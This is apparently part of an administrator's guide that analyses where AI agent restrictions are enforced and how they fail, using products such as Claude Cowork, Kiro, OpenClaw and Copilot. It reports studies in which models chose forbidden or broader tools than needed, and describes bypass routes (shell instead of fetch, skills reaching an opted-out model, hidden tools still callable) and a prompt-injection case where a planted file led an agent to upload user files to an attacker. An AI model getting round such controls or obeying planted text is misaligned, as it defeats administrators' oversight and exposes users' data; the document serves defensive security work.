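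A sub-agent's tools matter more than its name to an administrator trying to stop an agent from reading public pages. If the sub-agent inherits the main agent's restrictions, removing fetch and the shell from the main agent removes them from both. If it has its own tool list, the administrator has to check that list too.

### What the figures leave out

AuthorityLens measures what is possible, without estimating how often it happens. Even with the figures for OpenCode's Plan mode, the agent may nearly always follow the instruction to plan and leave files unedited. But the user then depends on the model to follow that instruction, including when it reads a page with hidden instructions.

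The counts also depend on the routes the researchers found. Chen and colleagues point out that finding a missed route could only increase the number of reachable outcomes, so their System Authority figures are lower bounds. It could also show that a smaller group can bring about an outcome, so the number of participants they give for each outcome is an upper bound. At least 76 outcomes are therefore reachable in Gemini CLI's Plan mode, and an administrator can't assume the other 523 are impossible.

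The researchers weight every outcome equally, whether it is reading a harmless file or replacing a password. The two outcomes that Full Access adds in Codex could matter more to a particular company than a hundred other outcomes. The researchers also count a reviewer as a full participant even if it approves everything. All three products may have changed since August 2026, so the comparison between modes is more useful as an illustration than as a guide to current versions.

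*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents choose a broader tool than they need. In each of 544 simulated tasks, an agent had three narrow tools and three broad ones, all able to do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, it might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open email and files. The narrow tools sometimes failed temporarily, as they would with a bad connection, and the researchers recorded whether the agent switched to a broad tool before trying the remaining narrow ones.

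Six of the eleven models chose a broad tool over a narrower one in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Models turned to broad tools much more often after narrow ones failed. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only five tasks, but used one in 13 more after one narrow tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. Instructions to prefer narrow tools had only a limited effect once tools began to fail, but additional training reduced the problem substantially.

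An agent whose fetch tool stops working may therefore turn to its shell without any hostile instructions. The experiment doesn't establish how often this would happen with a disabled feature, because the errors it used looked temporary. A model given a clear refusal and the reason for it might stop, or it might look for a way around the refusal. If the software leaves fetch out entirely, the model gets no error, but the shell may then be the most limited tool it has that can open a page. Using the shell would be sensible for the task but would still produce the outcome the administrator wanted to prevent.

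### DeepSeek in Copilot Cowork

A case from June 2026 involved access to an AI model rather than to the web. Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that works with a company's email, Teams messages and documents. Microsoft's admin center let organizations opt in to a preview of DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company. According to *Skill Accesses Deepseek Despite Copilot Cowork Admin Opt-out*, a 2026 post by the security vendor PromptArmor, Cowork could call DeepSeek even in an organization that had not opted in.

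The calls came from *skills*, packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Users can write their own, download them or share them with colleagues. Cowork runs a skill's code in a sandbox without general internet access, but the agent still has to communicate with Microsoft's servers. The code could use that connection to reach models that users couldn't select from the menu. The user's Cowork session authenticated the calls, so they needed no separate account or key. PromptArmor found the same gap for models from the French company Mistral.

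Cowork was in Alice's position here and the user was in Bob's. The user didn't have permission to choose DeepSeek but could ask Cowork, which was able to reach it. The opt-in setting controlled only the official way to choose the model, so the route through the code environment stayed open. Cowork's built-in skill scanner also failed to catch this, giving the skill that called DeepSeek a score of 100 and a "low risk" rating.

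On June 25, PromptArmor added that Microsoft had removed the DeepSeek setting from the admin center. Skills could still call the model, and the only way PromptArmor found to prevent this was to disable Cowork for every user. Removing the setting took away a misleading control but also left administrators with no sign that the model was available.

How much this mattered to an organization depends on why it had avoided DeepSeek. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026), published nine days before that update, reported that Microsoft was considering a modified version of DeepSeek V4 as a cheaper option for Cowork. Microsoft said the model would be optional and would run on Azure, its own cloud service, where customer data would stay. The models that PromptArmor could reach also appeared to run on Azure, so a company worried about sending data to DeepSeek itself has less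 reason for concern than the case first suggests. Running the model on Azure does not protect a company that distrusted the model's answers or feared that someone had tampered with its training.

PromptArmor also couldn't determine which contract terms covered the calls or whether Microsoft charged for them. A skill could write its own instructions for the other model, which would then answer requests that Cowork normally blocks.

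The findings come from one company that sells monitoring of AI products and so benefits from reports like this, although it made the skill available for others to inspect. Microsoft doesn't appear to have responded publicly, and it may have closed the route since June.

### Can anyone list every route?

The route test requires a complete R(x), but an administrator can't expect to list every route. A shell can run any program on the computer, an MCP server can add a tool overnight, and few people would have thought of Cowork's connection to its own servers as a way to reach DeepSeek. If one forgotten route can keep an outcome possible, an administrator can't prove that the outcome is off by checking a finite list.

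Miller dealt with the same problem in computer security. Calculating exactly which effects a program will be able to cause is intractable, because the answer depends on the behavior of every program it can interact with. But one can often calculate a larger set that is certain to include all of those effects. The program cannot cause any effect outside this set, but may or may not be able to cause a given effect inside it.

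| What someone examines | Difficulty, according to Miller | What a "no" proves |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | Trivial | Only that direct access is missing |
| Everything the program could eventually cause | Intractable | That the outcome is off |
| Which parts of the system can communicate | Easy | That the outcome is off |
| The same connections, plus the known behavior of some programs | "Interesting" | That the outcome is off |

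An analysis based only on connections produces many false alarms because it treats every program as if it will pass along anything it can. Adding correct information about how trusted programs behave removes some of these alarms without making a finding of "no route" less reliable.

To determine whether an agent can still read public web pages, an administrator can start with network connections instead of tools. If the computer running the agent can connect only to the company that hosts the model, no shell command can download a page directly from the web, including commands the administrator hasn't anticipated. The agent may still be able to read pages through the host if the host offers web search or fetches pages on its own servers. If the administrator has good reason to believe that the host offers neither for this account, they can conclude that the agent can't read public web pages.

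The same reasoning would have given the right answer for Cowork. Its code could reach servers that offered several models, so access to DeepSeek was a "maybe" even before anyone wrote a skill to try it. The sandbox had no general internet access, which could rule out using public websites directly, but not using a model on Microsoft's own servers.

A strict answer can require an administrator to give up useful connections. An MCP server run by another company counts as a possible route to the web, even if it is advertised as a tool for looking up invoices, because the administrator can't see what else it contacts. A server that the organization runs itself and that can reach only an internal database is easier to rule out. Miller's analysis also leaves out covert channels, in which programs communicate through mechanisms that weren't designed for communication.

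A list of routes is still useful because one working route proves that the agent can produce the outcome, and finding one takes much less effort than mapping every connection. An administrator who has blocked fetch but finds a shell command that does the same thing needs no further analysis. If every known route fails, there may be another that nobody has found yet. Ruling that out requires showing that the necessary connections don't exist, for example that the agent's computer has no network path to the public web.

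## Where a restriction is enforced

An administrator can try to close an agent's route to the web at several *enforcement points*, the places where something checks or blocks the agent's actions. A switch's label doesn't show which enforcement point the product uses, so two switches called "web search" can block very different actions.

### Four enforcement points

The table uses web fetch as the example.

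| Enforcement point | How it applies to fetch | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The prompt tells the model not to fetch pages | Fetches by a model that complies | Any call the model makes anyway |
| Tool list | The software leaves fetch off the model's list | The model choosing fetch from the list | Calls that use fetch's name anyway, unless something checks them |
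| Execution | The software refuses each call to fetch | Every call to fetch | Other tools that can load a page |
| Network or operating system | A firewall or sandbox blocks the connection | Every program behind the block | Requests from other machines, such as the vendor's servers |

Only the instruction depends on the model's cooperation. The other three can work even if hidden text on a page has misled the model.

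Claude Code has all four, according to Anthropic's documentation covering version 2.1.292. Written guidance, in the prompt or in a project file called CLAUDE.md, influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the software allows. A rule that denies a whole tool removes that tool from the model's list. A narrower rule, such as one against commands that delete files, leaves the shell on the list but blocks matching calls. An optional sandbox limits which files and sites shell commands can reach.

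Some restrictions only work at one of these points. The software that runs the fetch tool can distinguish an address the user typed from one the model made up. A firewall can block a site, but it can't make this distinction because it has no record of the conversation. An instruction can cover matters of judgment, such as keeping hints about an unreleased product out of search queries. A program would struggle to recognize those hints.

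### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight principles for designing controls on access to computers. They picture a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who checks everyone who asks to enter. Their principle of *complete mediation* is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority."

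The principle covers startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permissions may have changed since.

For an agent, complete mediation means that the software checks every tool call against the current policy before running it, wherever the tool came from. Claude Code used to fall short of this when a user opened the permissions menu while the agent was working. The software held the request until the turn ended, so the agent kept working under the old rules. Since version 2.1.234, a new rule applies from the next tool call.

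Three of the other principles help explain the flaws below:

- *Fail-safe defaults*: access should depend on permission, with everything else refused. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something people need, so they notice it. A mistake in a list of exclusions lets something through, and nobody may notice.
- *Open design*: a control shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works.
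- *Economy of mechanism*: controls should be small and simple enough to inspect, because people rarely discover an unwanted way in during normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one may still be acceptable, but someone should find out why.

### Telling the model which tools to avoid

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) tests how often models choose tools that a policy forbids. It uses 507 tool definitions based on real services like Stripe and Slack. Each tool is labeled by area, such as payments, analytics or identity.

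Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which an agent assigned to one area received a request that called for a tool from another. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer asked an analytics agent to issue a refund. The tasks included 50 of each of four types: direct requests, requests that only implied the forbidden action, claims of special authority, and harmless requests that led up to a forbidden one. The model received 71 to 182 tools and had to choose one, because the test didn't let it decline.

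Each model did the tasks under three conditions: with all the tools and no guidance, with all the tools and an instruction that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest, and with only the permitted tools. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
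| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

When models were told which tools were forbidden, they still chose them in 4% to 37% of scenarios. The paper's abstract reports 48–68% "even when explicitly instructed not to", but that range comes from the condition without an instruction, so it mostly reflects how often a forbidden tool suited the request best.

The instruction nearly solved the problem for Llama but barely helped Qwen, a model of similar size. Haiku did worst on tasks involving claims of authority, choosing a forbidden tool in 96% of them without the instruction and 22% with it. So an administrator can't assume that an instruction will keep working after the vendor changes the model.

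These rates probably overstate how often an agent would break such an instruction in ordinary use, because the tasks were adversarial and the models had no way to refuse. In a follow-up test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. When the instruction was the only restriction, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. But Haiku also completed fewer than a fifth of 140 legitimate requests, so it may have had a general tendency not to call tools.

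All three models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may follow such instructions more reliably. But an instruction does not provide complete mediation, even if a model always follows it, because no software checks the call. Instructions can also use many tokens. Uppala estimates that listing the permitted tools from a collection of 500 would add about 25,000 tokens to every request, while filtering the list took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine.

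### Why removing the tools gave zero

The 0% in the last column follows from the test's design. The software removed every forbidden tool, then made the model choose from what was left. A model that chose at random would also have scored 0%. Uppala acknowledges that the result holds "by construction" and presents it as a guarantee that no instruction can provide.

The guarantee applies only when a model chooses a tool from the list. Uppala's system, a proxy between agents and their MCP servers, has a second check that should refuse calls to hidden tools. A model might make such a call because it invented the tool's name or found it in hostile text. The paper describes this check but reports no test of it.

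The result also depends on correct labels. If someone labels a tool "analytics" but it can also issue refunds, the filter lets analytics agents use it. A permitted tool may also offer another route to the forbidden outcome. Uppala excludes other problems from the guarantee, including malicious tool descriptions and agents that pass work to other agents with broader permissions.

Removing tools can also have side effects. In the follow-up test, Llama still called a tool in 71% of the requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy, even though the forbidden ones were no longer visible to it.

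### OpenClaw added tools after filtering

A filter can block only the tools that pass through it. Before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw filtered its core tools according to the owner's policy and then added bundled tools from MCP or the Language Server Protocol (LSP), which supplies information about program code. The agent could therefore receive bundled tools that the policy would have denied.

In simplified form, the faulty order was:

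```
tools = core_tools
tools = keep only those in tools that the policy permits
tools = tools + bundled_tools        # nothing checks these
give tools to the agent
```

The correct order is:

```
tools = core_tools + bundled_tools
tools = keep only those in tools that the policy permits
give tools to the agent
```

Suppose the policy permits only a tool for reading files. The core tools are the file reader and a shell, and a bundled server adds a tool for opening web pages. In the faulty order, the filter runs before the server adds its tool, so it removes the shell but the agent still gets the web tool. In the correct order, the filter runs last and the agent gets only the file reader.

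OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the original advisory. The flaw affected only installations that had both a bundled source of tools and a policy that should have restricted it. The policy could be a list of permitted or denied tools, a rule reserving tools for the owner, or a restriction on sandboxes or sub-agents. The flaw didn't let an outsider break into OpenClaw over the internet without logging in.

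The fix checks the bundled tools against policy separately before adding them to the rest. It applies in normal sessions and during compaction, when the software condenses a long conversation. The result is the same as the pseudocode's, provided both checks apply the same rules. A single filter at the end would be easier to keep correct if developers later add a third source of tools.

The flaw's identifier is CVE-2026-44998. Organizations rated its severity differently on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10:

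| Scored by | CVSS version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4.0 | 4.8 (medium) |
| VulnCheck | 4.0 | 2.3 (low) |
| VulnCheck | 3.1 | 5.4 (medium) |
| GitLab | 3.1 | 5.2 (medium) |

The GitHub score comes from the OSV entry, and the security company VulnCheck's two scores come from the official record, the CVE Program's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.20* (2026). GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) gives the fourth. GitHub and GitLab assumed that an attacker needed access to the machine, while VulnCheck scored the flaw as reachable over a network, even though its own description refers to attackers with "local agent access". The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation as of May 11, 2026.

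OpenClaw's error violated complete mediation because one group of tools bypassed the check. Checking the same policy again at each call would have stopped a forbidden tool that was already on the list. The flaw would also have been hard to notice in normal use, because owners could see their policy removing core tools as expected and an extra tool causes no error message.

### mcp-server-kubernetes hid tools but still ran them

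The opposite mistake is to filter the tool list correctly but check nothing afterwards. The mcp-server-kubernetes server lets agents manage Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many computers. It had three settings for restricting its tools: one permitted only tools that read information, another excluded destructive tools, and a third permitted only tools listed by name.

An MCP server handles a request for its list of tools separately from a request to run one. Before version 3.6.0, mcp-server-kubernetes applied its tool restrictions only to the list. If a client called a hidden tool by name, the server ran it. *MCP Server Kubernetes* (2026), a copy of the original advisory hosted by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), describes the control as "effectively cosmetic".

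Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security discovered the flaw. In the advisory's tests of all three settings on a running Kubernetes system, the tool for deleting resources was missing from the list each time but still worked when called by name. Other tools that stayed available could run commands inside applications and manage the computers those applications ran on.

The server could also require an access token, but the token controlled only who could connect. An authenticated client meant to have a single read-only tool could still delete things. Version 3.6.0 fixed the flaw by applying the list's filter at the start of every call as well.

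*mcp-server-kubernetes Affected By Tool Access Control Bypass* (CVE Program, 2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-46519, with a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8 (high). The damage an attacker could do depended on the permissions of the server's account. According to the advisory, development and test systems often give that account full administrative rights, which would let anyone who could connect to the server take over the whole system.

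The server violated complete mediation because it checked requests to see tools but not requests to run them. It also violated open design, since the restriction worked only if clients didn't know the hidden tools' names, which anyone could read in the project's public code.

Uppala's 0% result doesn't establish whether a server would reject a call to a forbidden tool. A model given the flawed Kubernetes server's restricted list would also have chosen forbidden tools 0% of the time, because it could choose only from that list. To find the flaw, a tester has to call a tool that isn't on the list.

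### Checks that depend on the wording of a command

Software can check every call and still miss some actions it should refuse. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text that the model writes. Claude Code splits a series of commands and checks each one, so a rule against "git push", which uploads code, still catches that command within a longer series. The rule misses the command when certain options appear between "git" and "push". Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program."

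Rules about web addresses are especially fragile. An administrator might permit download commands only for GitHub, but a command can reach the same site through a different protocol, a redirect, or an address stored in a variable. If a rule permits only recognized forms of a command, an unexpected form usually just causes an unnecessary prompt, whereas a rule that tries to list every forbidden form can let the command through.

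Rules about files have a similar gap. If an administrator denies access to a file, Claude Code blocks its built-in file tools from opening it, along with common shell commands that name it. But the rule doesn't apply to a program that opens the file itself, because Claude Code checks the command that starts the program without checking what the program does.

Blocking a list of download commands is a weak way for an administrator to keep an agent off the web if the agent can still use the shell.

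### Blocking the effect outside the agent

A sandbox can limit a program without interpreting the command that started it. When a program in Claude Code's sandbox tries to open a file or contact a site, the limits apply however the model worded the command. They also apply to any other programs that the first program starts.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so the built-in file and web tools still depend on permission rules. An administrator may not realize that a rule denying "WebFetch" removes the tool without changing which sites sandboxed shell commands may contact. A rule that denies fetches from a specific domain, however, also adds that domain to the sandbox's list of blocked sites.

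When the sandbox is on, sandboxed commands run by default without asking the user, even if an administrator has added a rule that every shell command needs approval. Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for that approval. More specific rules, such as one requiring approval for uploading code, still apply, and the general rule still applies in plan mode.

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, but users may be able to change them. According to a University of Vermont support page from August 2026, Claude Code combines sandbox rules from several levels of settings, and a rule that allows reading a file overrides one that denies it. Users can therefore widen the sandbox's read access, but they can't override an administrator's deny rule for Claude Code's built-in tools. To protect a file, the university's staff need one rule for the built-in tools and another for programs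 that the shell runs.

A company firewall has a similar limit, because it can block only traffic that passes through the company's network. In local sessions, Kiro's fetch tool runs on the user's computer, so a firewall can block its requests. In Kiro's web and mobile versions, and in cloud sessions started from its other apps, the tool runs in a sandbox that Kiro manages. Requests from there follow the sandbox's internet settings, according to Kiro's documentation from October 2026.

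Searches that the model's host runs can also get past a firewall. In Claude Desktop on third-party providers, these searches travel over the same connection as the user's messages. Anthropic notes that they need no firewall rules beyond those for reaching the model. The app's list of allowed sites doesn't block them either, because it covers only traffic from the user's side.

A network block provides nearly complete mediation of connections from the machines behind it, but an administrator who relies on one has to know which computer runs each tool.

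### Enforcement on the user's own device

A check that covers every call may still fail if the user controls the computer that runs it. In February 2026, Kiro warned administrators in its documentation that its switch for web search and web fetch was "enforced on the client side", meaning by the app on the user's device, and that users could circumvent it.

The same warning was still in Kiro's guide to web tools on October 9, 2026. A separate page for administrators, which Kiro updated on November 26, omits it and describes the disabled tools as hidden from users. That page doesn't mention any move to checks on Kiro's servers, so the missing warning is weak evidence that anything has changed. It is safer for administrators to assume that the warning still applies.

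Kiro's *MCP* (August 2026) gives a similar warning about Kiro's controls on MCP servers and notes that users with administrative access to their own machines can get around them. Many software developers have this access because they need to install and configure programs.

How much this matters depends on whom the administrator wants to restrict. If the aim is to stop agents from opening web pages while employees use Kiro normally, a switch in the app may be enough, but it can't reliably stop an employee determined to get around it. An agent with a shell is harder to restrict because its commands usually run with the employee's rights. If the employee can change the files that control a restriction, the agent may be able to change them too.

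Kiro offers a stronger control on the device. Administrators can put a policy file in a folder that the operating system protects, so changing the file requires administrator rights. According to Kiro's guide to these policies, they apply to both its code editor and its command-line version on that machine. They can deny an action or require approval for it, but they can't grant new permissions. When a policy and a user's own rule conflict, Kiro applies the stricter one.

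The guide recommends these policy files for detailed restrictions and the console switch for turning off a whole feature. An administrator who follows that advice to turn off web access will use the console switch, which is the control that carries the warning. But a policy file can also deny web search and web fetch entirely, as Kiro's example does. The example also denies two common download commands in the shell, though other programs can probably still make web requests.

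An agent or employee with an ordinary user account can't edit the protected file, but someone with administrator rights can. The policy file therefore still doesn't provide complete mediation on a computer that its user fully controls.

Claude Code enforces a user's deny rules differently in personal and company-managed sessions. Users can install add-ons, called mods, that approve or refuse tool calls. If the machine has no administrator settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise account, a mod can approve a call that the user's own deny rules refuse. If the machine has administrator settings or the user is logged in through one of those accounts, Anthropic says the call stays blocked by default, though the organization can change this. A deny rule that a developer tests on a personal account may therefore behave differently on a company laptop.

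## Which products and connections a setting covers

When an administrator turns off web search in one product, agents in the vendor's other products may keep searching, even though the software enforces the setting correctly. Vendors offer the same agent through several interfaces, such as a chat window and a browser extension, and these don't all follow the same settings. Within a single product, a setting may also apply to only some network connections.

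Some vendors state plainly what a setting covers. Kiro's guide, for example, names the code editor and the command-line versions that its web tools switch covers. For other products, administrators have to work out the coverage from several pages, which may be inconsistent.

### Web search in Claude Cowork

Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers can use both Chat and Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks. Owners control web search with a switch on the Capabilities settings page. Descriptions published in 2026 differ on whether this switch covers Cowork.

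Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, as archived on March 27, 2026, says owners can turn off web search for both Chat and Cowork. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026), last updated on June 12, says the switch affects only Chat and that search is "always enabled for Cowork". Even the most restrictive setup in PromptArmor's guide includes web search.

PromptArmor may have written that entry before March. It first published the guide in January, and it added a dated correction to another setting but not to this one. Anthropic's February safety guide doesn't mention any way to turn off search in Cowork, which fits this explanation. Organizations may also have been running different versions of Cowork. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* noted that customers who had joined during the research preview were still on an older architecture,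 but Anthropic doesn't connect that difference to web search. It is also possible that the switch didn't work as documented.

The later sources agree with Anthropic's March page. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide updated in September, lists web search as something owners can disable separately. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* stated in October that the switch covers Cowork and Chat, and Anthropic's help page still said so on November 27. This documentation applies to organizations that keep the two products separate. Anthropic documents its combined version elsewhere.

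Harmonic may have relied on Anthropic's documentation, so its agreement is only weak evidence of what the software does. An owner who needs to be sure can turn the switch off and ask Cowork to search.

### Web fetch in cloud and local sessions

The current pages are less clear about whether the search switch also controls web fetch. It does in Chat, but for Cowork, Anthropic mentions only search. According to the November help page, Cowork's fetch tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared. If fetch stays on after an owner turns off search, the agent should be able to open only the shared addresses.

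The same page says that fetch runs on Anthropic's servers and that the organization's network settings don't limit it. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, in a copy from October, says that in local sessions fetches run on the user's device and are subject to those settings. Both could be right, because Cowork sessions can run on Anthropic's servers or on the user's computer, and the help page may describe only the first kind.

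Two other accounts suggest that network settings limit at least some fetches. PromptArmor recorded a change on May 29 that let administrators control which sites Cowork may fetch when it processes search results. In the forum thread *Network egress issues*, a user reported that Cowork did not open the user's website and cited the network settings as the reason. The user had already added the site to the permitted list, but Cowork opened it only after the user started a new task.

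Where a session runs also determines which of a company's other controls apply. Companies often manage staff laptops through device policies, and Anthropic supports policies that block local MCP servers and desktop extensions. These policies apply to local sessions and to anything a cloud session does through the desktop app, but not to the rest of a cloud session's work.

Network traffic from a cloud session can also leave from two places. Shell commands connect from Anthropic's servers, while web pages that Claude opens in a browser load from the user's computer, even if the user is giving instructions from a phone. A company firewall could therefore block a site in the browser while a shell command in the same session can still reach it.

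### Cowork's two browsers

Turning off web search doesn't turn off Cowork's two browsers. One is part of the Claude Desktop app, and the other is the user's own Chrome browser, which Claude controls through the Claude in Chrome extension. Each has its own switch, so an owner can turn off one and leave the other available.

The choice of browser affects what Claude can see. In Chrome, Claude works with the accounts the user is signed in to. The built-in browser starts without those logins, but users can import cookies, the stored data that keeps them signed in to sites. Owners can turn off cookie imports with another switch, but users can still sign in to sites directly in the built-in browser.

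If an organization leaves both browsers on, each user chooses a preferred one. When that browser isn't available and the user hasn't asked for a specific browser, Claude tells the user and continues in the other. Some tasks may therefore run in Chrome even if the owner expects staff to use the built-in browser, perhaps because it has fewer logins.

Owners can also allow or block specific sites for Claude. Harmonic Security found in September that Anthropic's articles were inconsistent about whether the built-in browser followed the list set for the Chrome extension. According to Anthropic's current page, one list governs both. But PromptArmor reported by June that the blocked-sites list didn't appear to restrict access in its tests of the extension, so the list is worth checking too.

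The table summarizes the separate controls for Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans. The organization's *egress* (outgoing network traffic) settings limit which sites the agent's code may contact.

| How Cowork can reach the web | Where an owner can turn it off | Do the egress settings limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Capabilities page | No |
| Web fetch | No separate switch listed | Anthropic's pages differ |
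| Built-in browser | Capabilities page | Not stated |
| Claude in Chrome | Its own settings page | No |
| Other MCP servers | Connector settings | No |
| Shell commands | Egress settings | Yes |

An owner who sets egress to "no access" can therefore be sure of restricting only one of these routes. Pluto Security, which examined Cowork's internals, describes three layers of network protection around Cowork's code and notes that web search bypasses all of them. It recommends turning web search off unless approved work requires it.

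### Settings that cover more or less than their labels suggest

Turning off the switch for the built-in browser also limits the browser in Claude Code to local development servers, which programmers use to preview their own work. PromptArmor found that Cowork plugins require skills, which in turn require a setting for running code in the cloud. The label on that setting refers only to Chat, but an owner who turns it off to restrict Chat will also stop people from using plugins in Cowork.

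Other settings cover less than an administrator might expect. Harmonic notes that Cowork's administrator settings don't apply to Claude's add-ins for Microsoft Office, which have their own settings. It also notes that Claude Code's browser extension works in Edge, Brave and several other browsers, so a company policy that blocks it only in Chrome leaves it available in the others.

An organization's settings also apply only to its own accounts. If an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, the organization's switches for search, browsers and plugins have no effect on that session. Enterprise customers can prevent this with *tenant restrictions*, which aren't available to Team customers. The company's network adds a label to each request to Anthropic listing the permitted organizations, and Anthropic refuses requests from accounts outside them. According to Harmonic,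 the documentation lists the website and the desktop app as covered but doesn't mention mobile apps or the Chrome extension.

### One request by three paths

Organizations that run Claude Desktop on third-party providers have a different network control, a list called coworkEgressAllowedHosts. A *host* is the named computer or service that a request goes to, such as example.com. The list's effect depends on which software sends the request, although its name suggests that Cowork can contact only the hosts on it.

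If the list contains only the company's documentation site and an employee asks about a recall notice on a supplier's site, the agent might look for the notice with a search, a fetch or a shell command.

If the agent searches the web, the cloud provider usually runs the search, and the list doesn't cover that search. The results may still include text from the supplier's page.

An administrator can instead have the desktop app send searches to a provider such as Brave. These requests leave from the employee's computer, but Anthropic says the list doesn't apply to them either, because the app sends them from outside the sandbox. The employer's firewall can block them, and must allow the search provider's address for these searches to work.

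If the agent uses web fetch in Cowork, the desktop app makes the request. It compares the address with the list before sending anything, and repeats the check if the site redirects the request. The supplier's site isn't on the list, so the app blocks the request.

In a Code session, the agent can load the supplier's page. The desktop app passes the list to Claude Code as *allow rules*, which let fetches from listed sites go ahead without the user's approval but don't block fetches from other sites.

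The same is true of allowedDomains, the list of sites in Claude Code's own sandbox settings, which according to Anthropic "doesn't limit WebFetch".

In Cowork, the agent's shell commands run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. The virtual machine blocks connections to unlisted hosts, so a command can't download the supplier's page. In a Code session on a Mac, Claude Code's sandbox normally blocks the command too. That sandbox doesn't run on Windows, or on Linux machines that lack the software it needs, so the list wouldn't stop the command there.

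The table shows which requests the list limits.

| Request | Cowork | Code sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Search run by the provider | Not limited | Not limited |
| Search sent by the desktop app | Not limited | Not limited |
| Web fetch | Limited to listed hosts | Not limited; listed hosts need no approval |
| Web fetch through the organization's own MCP server | Not limited | Not limited |
| Shell command in a sandbox | Limited to listed hosts, plus any that a plugin declares for its own tool | Limited to listed hosts |
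| Shell command where the sandbox doesn't run | Does not apply | Not limited |

Anthropic notes that if a user's own Claude Code settings exclude a command from the sandbox, the command runs outside it after the usual permission check. Local MCP servers and hooks that run commands also run outside the sandbox and can contact hosts that aren't on the list of allowed hosts.

The difference between Cowork and Code is easy to miss because both get their settings from one configuration. An administrator could test the list in Cowork, see that an unlisted site is blocked, and reasonably conclude that the list works. An employee could still fetch that site from a Code session in the same app.

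### Proxies

Many companies send staff traffic through a *proxy*, a server that passes requests on and can record or inspect them. Anthropic's *Network proxy* explains that Claude Desktop on third-party providers has three parts that make connections: the app, the Claude Code engine that runs the agent, and Cowork's sandboxed shell. They don't all choose a proxy in the same way, so a company's proxy may not receive every request.

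On Mac and Windows, an administrator can set one proxy for all three. On Linux, Cowork's shell connects directly instead of through the proxy, though the list of permitted hosts still applies. If a user runs a Code session on another machine over SSH, the agent uses that machine's network connection instead of the laptop's proxy.

Some programs also ignore proxy settings and connect directly if the network allows it. Anthropic's documentation describes a proxy setting as "routing, not enforcement". To make sure traffic leaves only through the proxy, a company has to block direct connections at its firewall.

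Even then, the proxy doesn't carry the requests that the model's provider makes when it runs a search.

### GitHub's firewall for Copilot

The firewall for GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, has a similar limit. It is on by default in the environment that GitHub runs for the agent, but it applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the environment before the agent begins.

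When an administrator blocks a site in this firewall, shell commands can't contact it, but an MCP server may still be able to. GitHub lists this among the firewall's limitations and warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

Copilot cloud agent and Copilot code review, which comments on proposed changes, share a settings page called "Internet access". Each has its own section and rules there, so tightening the rules for one doesn't tighten them for the other.

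When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the proposed code change, naming the blocked address and the command that made the request. The warning helps people notice blocks they didn't intend. No warning appears for requests from MCP servers, because the firewall doesn't check those requests.

### What an approved address lets an agent do

A network list can cover the right connection and still permit more than the administrator intended. In its May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes such a flaw in Cowork. The product had to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network controls permitted their address. But that address also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

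An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in a user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. The network control allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. PromptArmor's guide describes what appears to be the same flaw and dates the demonstration to January 2026.

Anthropic's engineers now suggest treating each entry in the list of allowed addresses as a "capability grant", because allowing an address gives the agent access to every function available there. They had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. In Miller's terms, an entry gives the agent permission to contact a server, and the agent's authority includes whatever that server will do in response.

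The fix is a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those that carry the session's own credentials, so the agent can't use someone else's account. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by other customers' software.

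This protects one address, but customers add others. Anthropic warns organizations using third-party providers that many customers may share a host, such as a cloud company's storage service. If the list permits that host, a shell command can use credentials for any account there to send data outside the organization. An administrator may have added the host so the agent could reach the company's own files, but the list doesn't record that purpose.

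Unwanted text can also come from a permitted host. Pluto Security found that Cowork's default list of permitted hosts on Team and Enterprise plans included GitHub and two services that distribute software packages. These are sensible choices for an agent that writes code, but the public writes much of their content. An organization can't assume that a short list will keep public web text away from the model.

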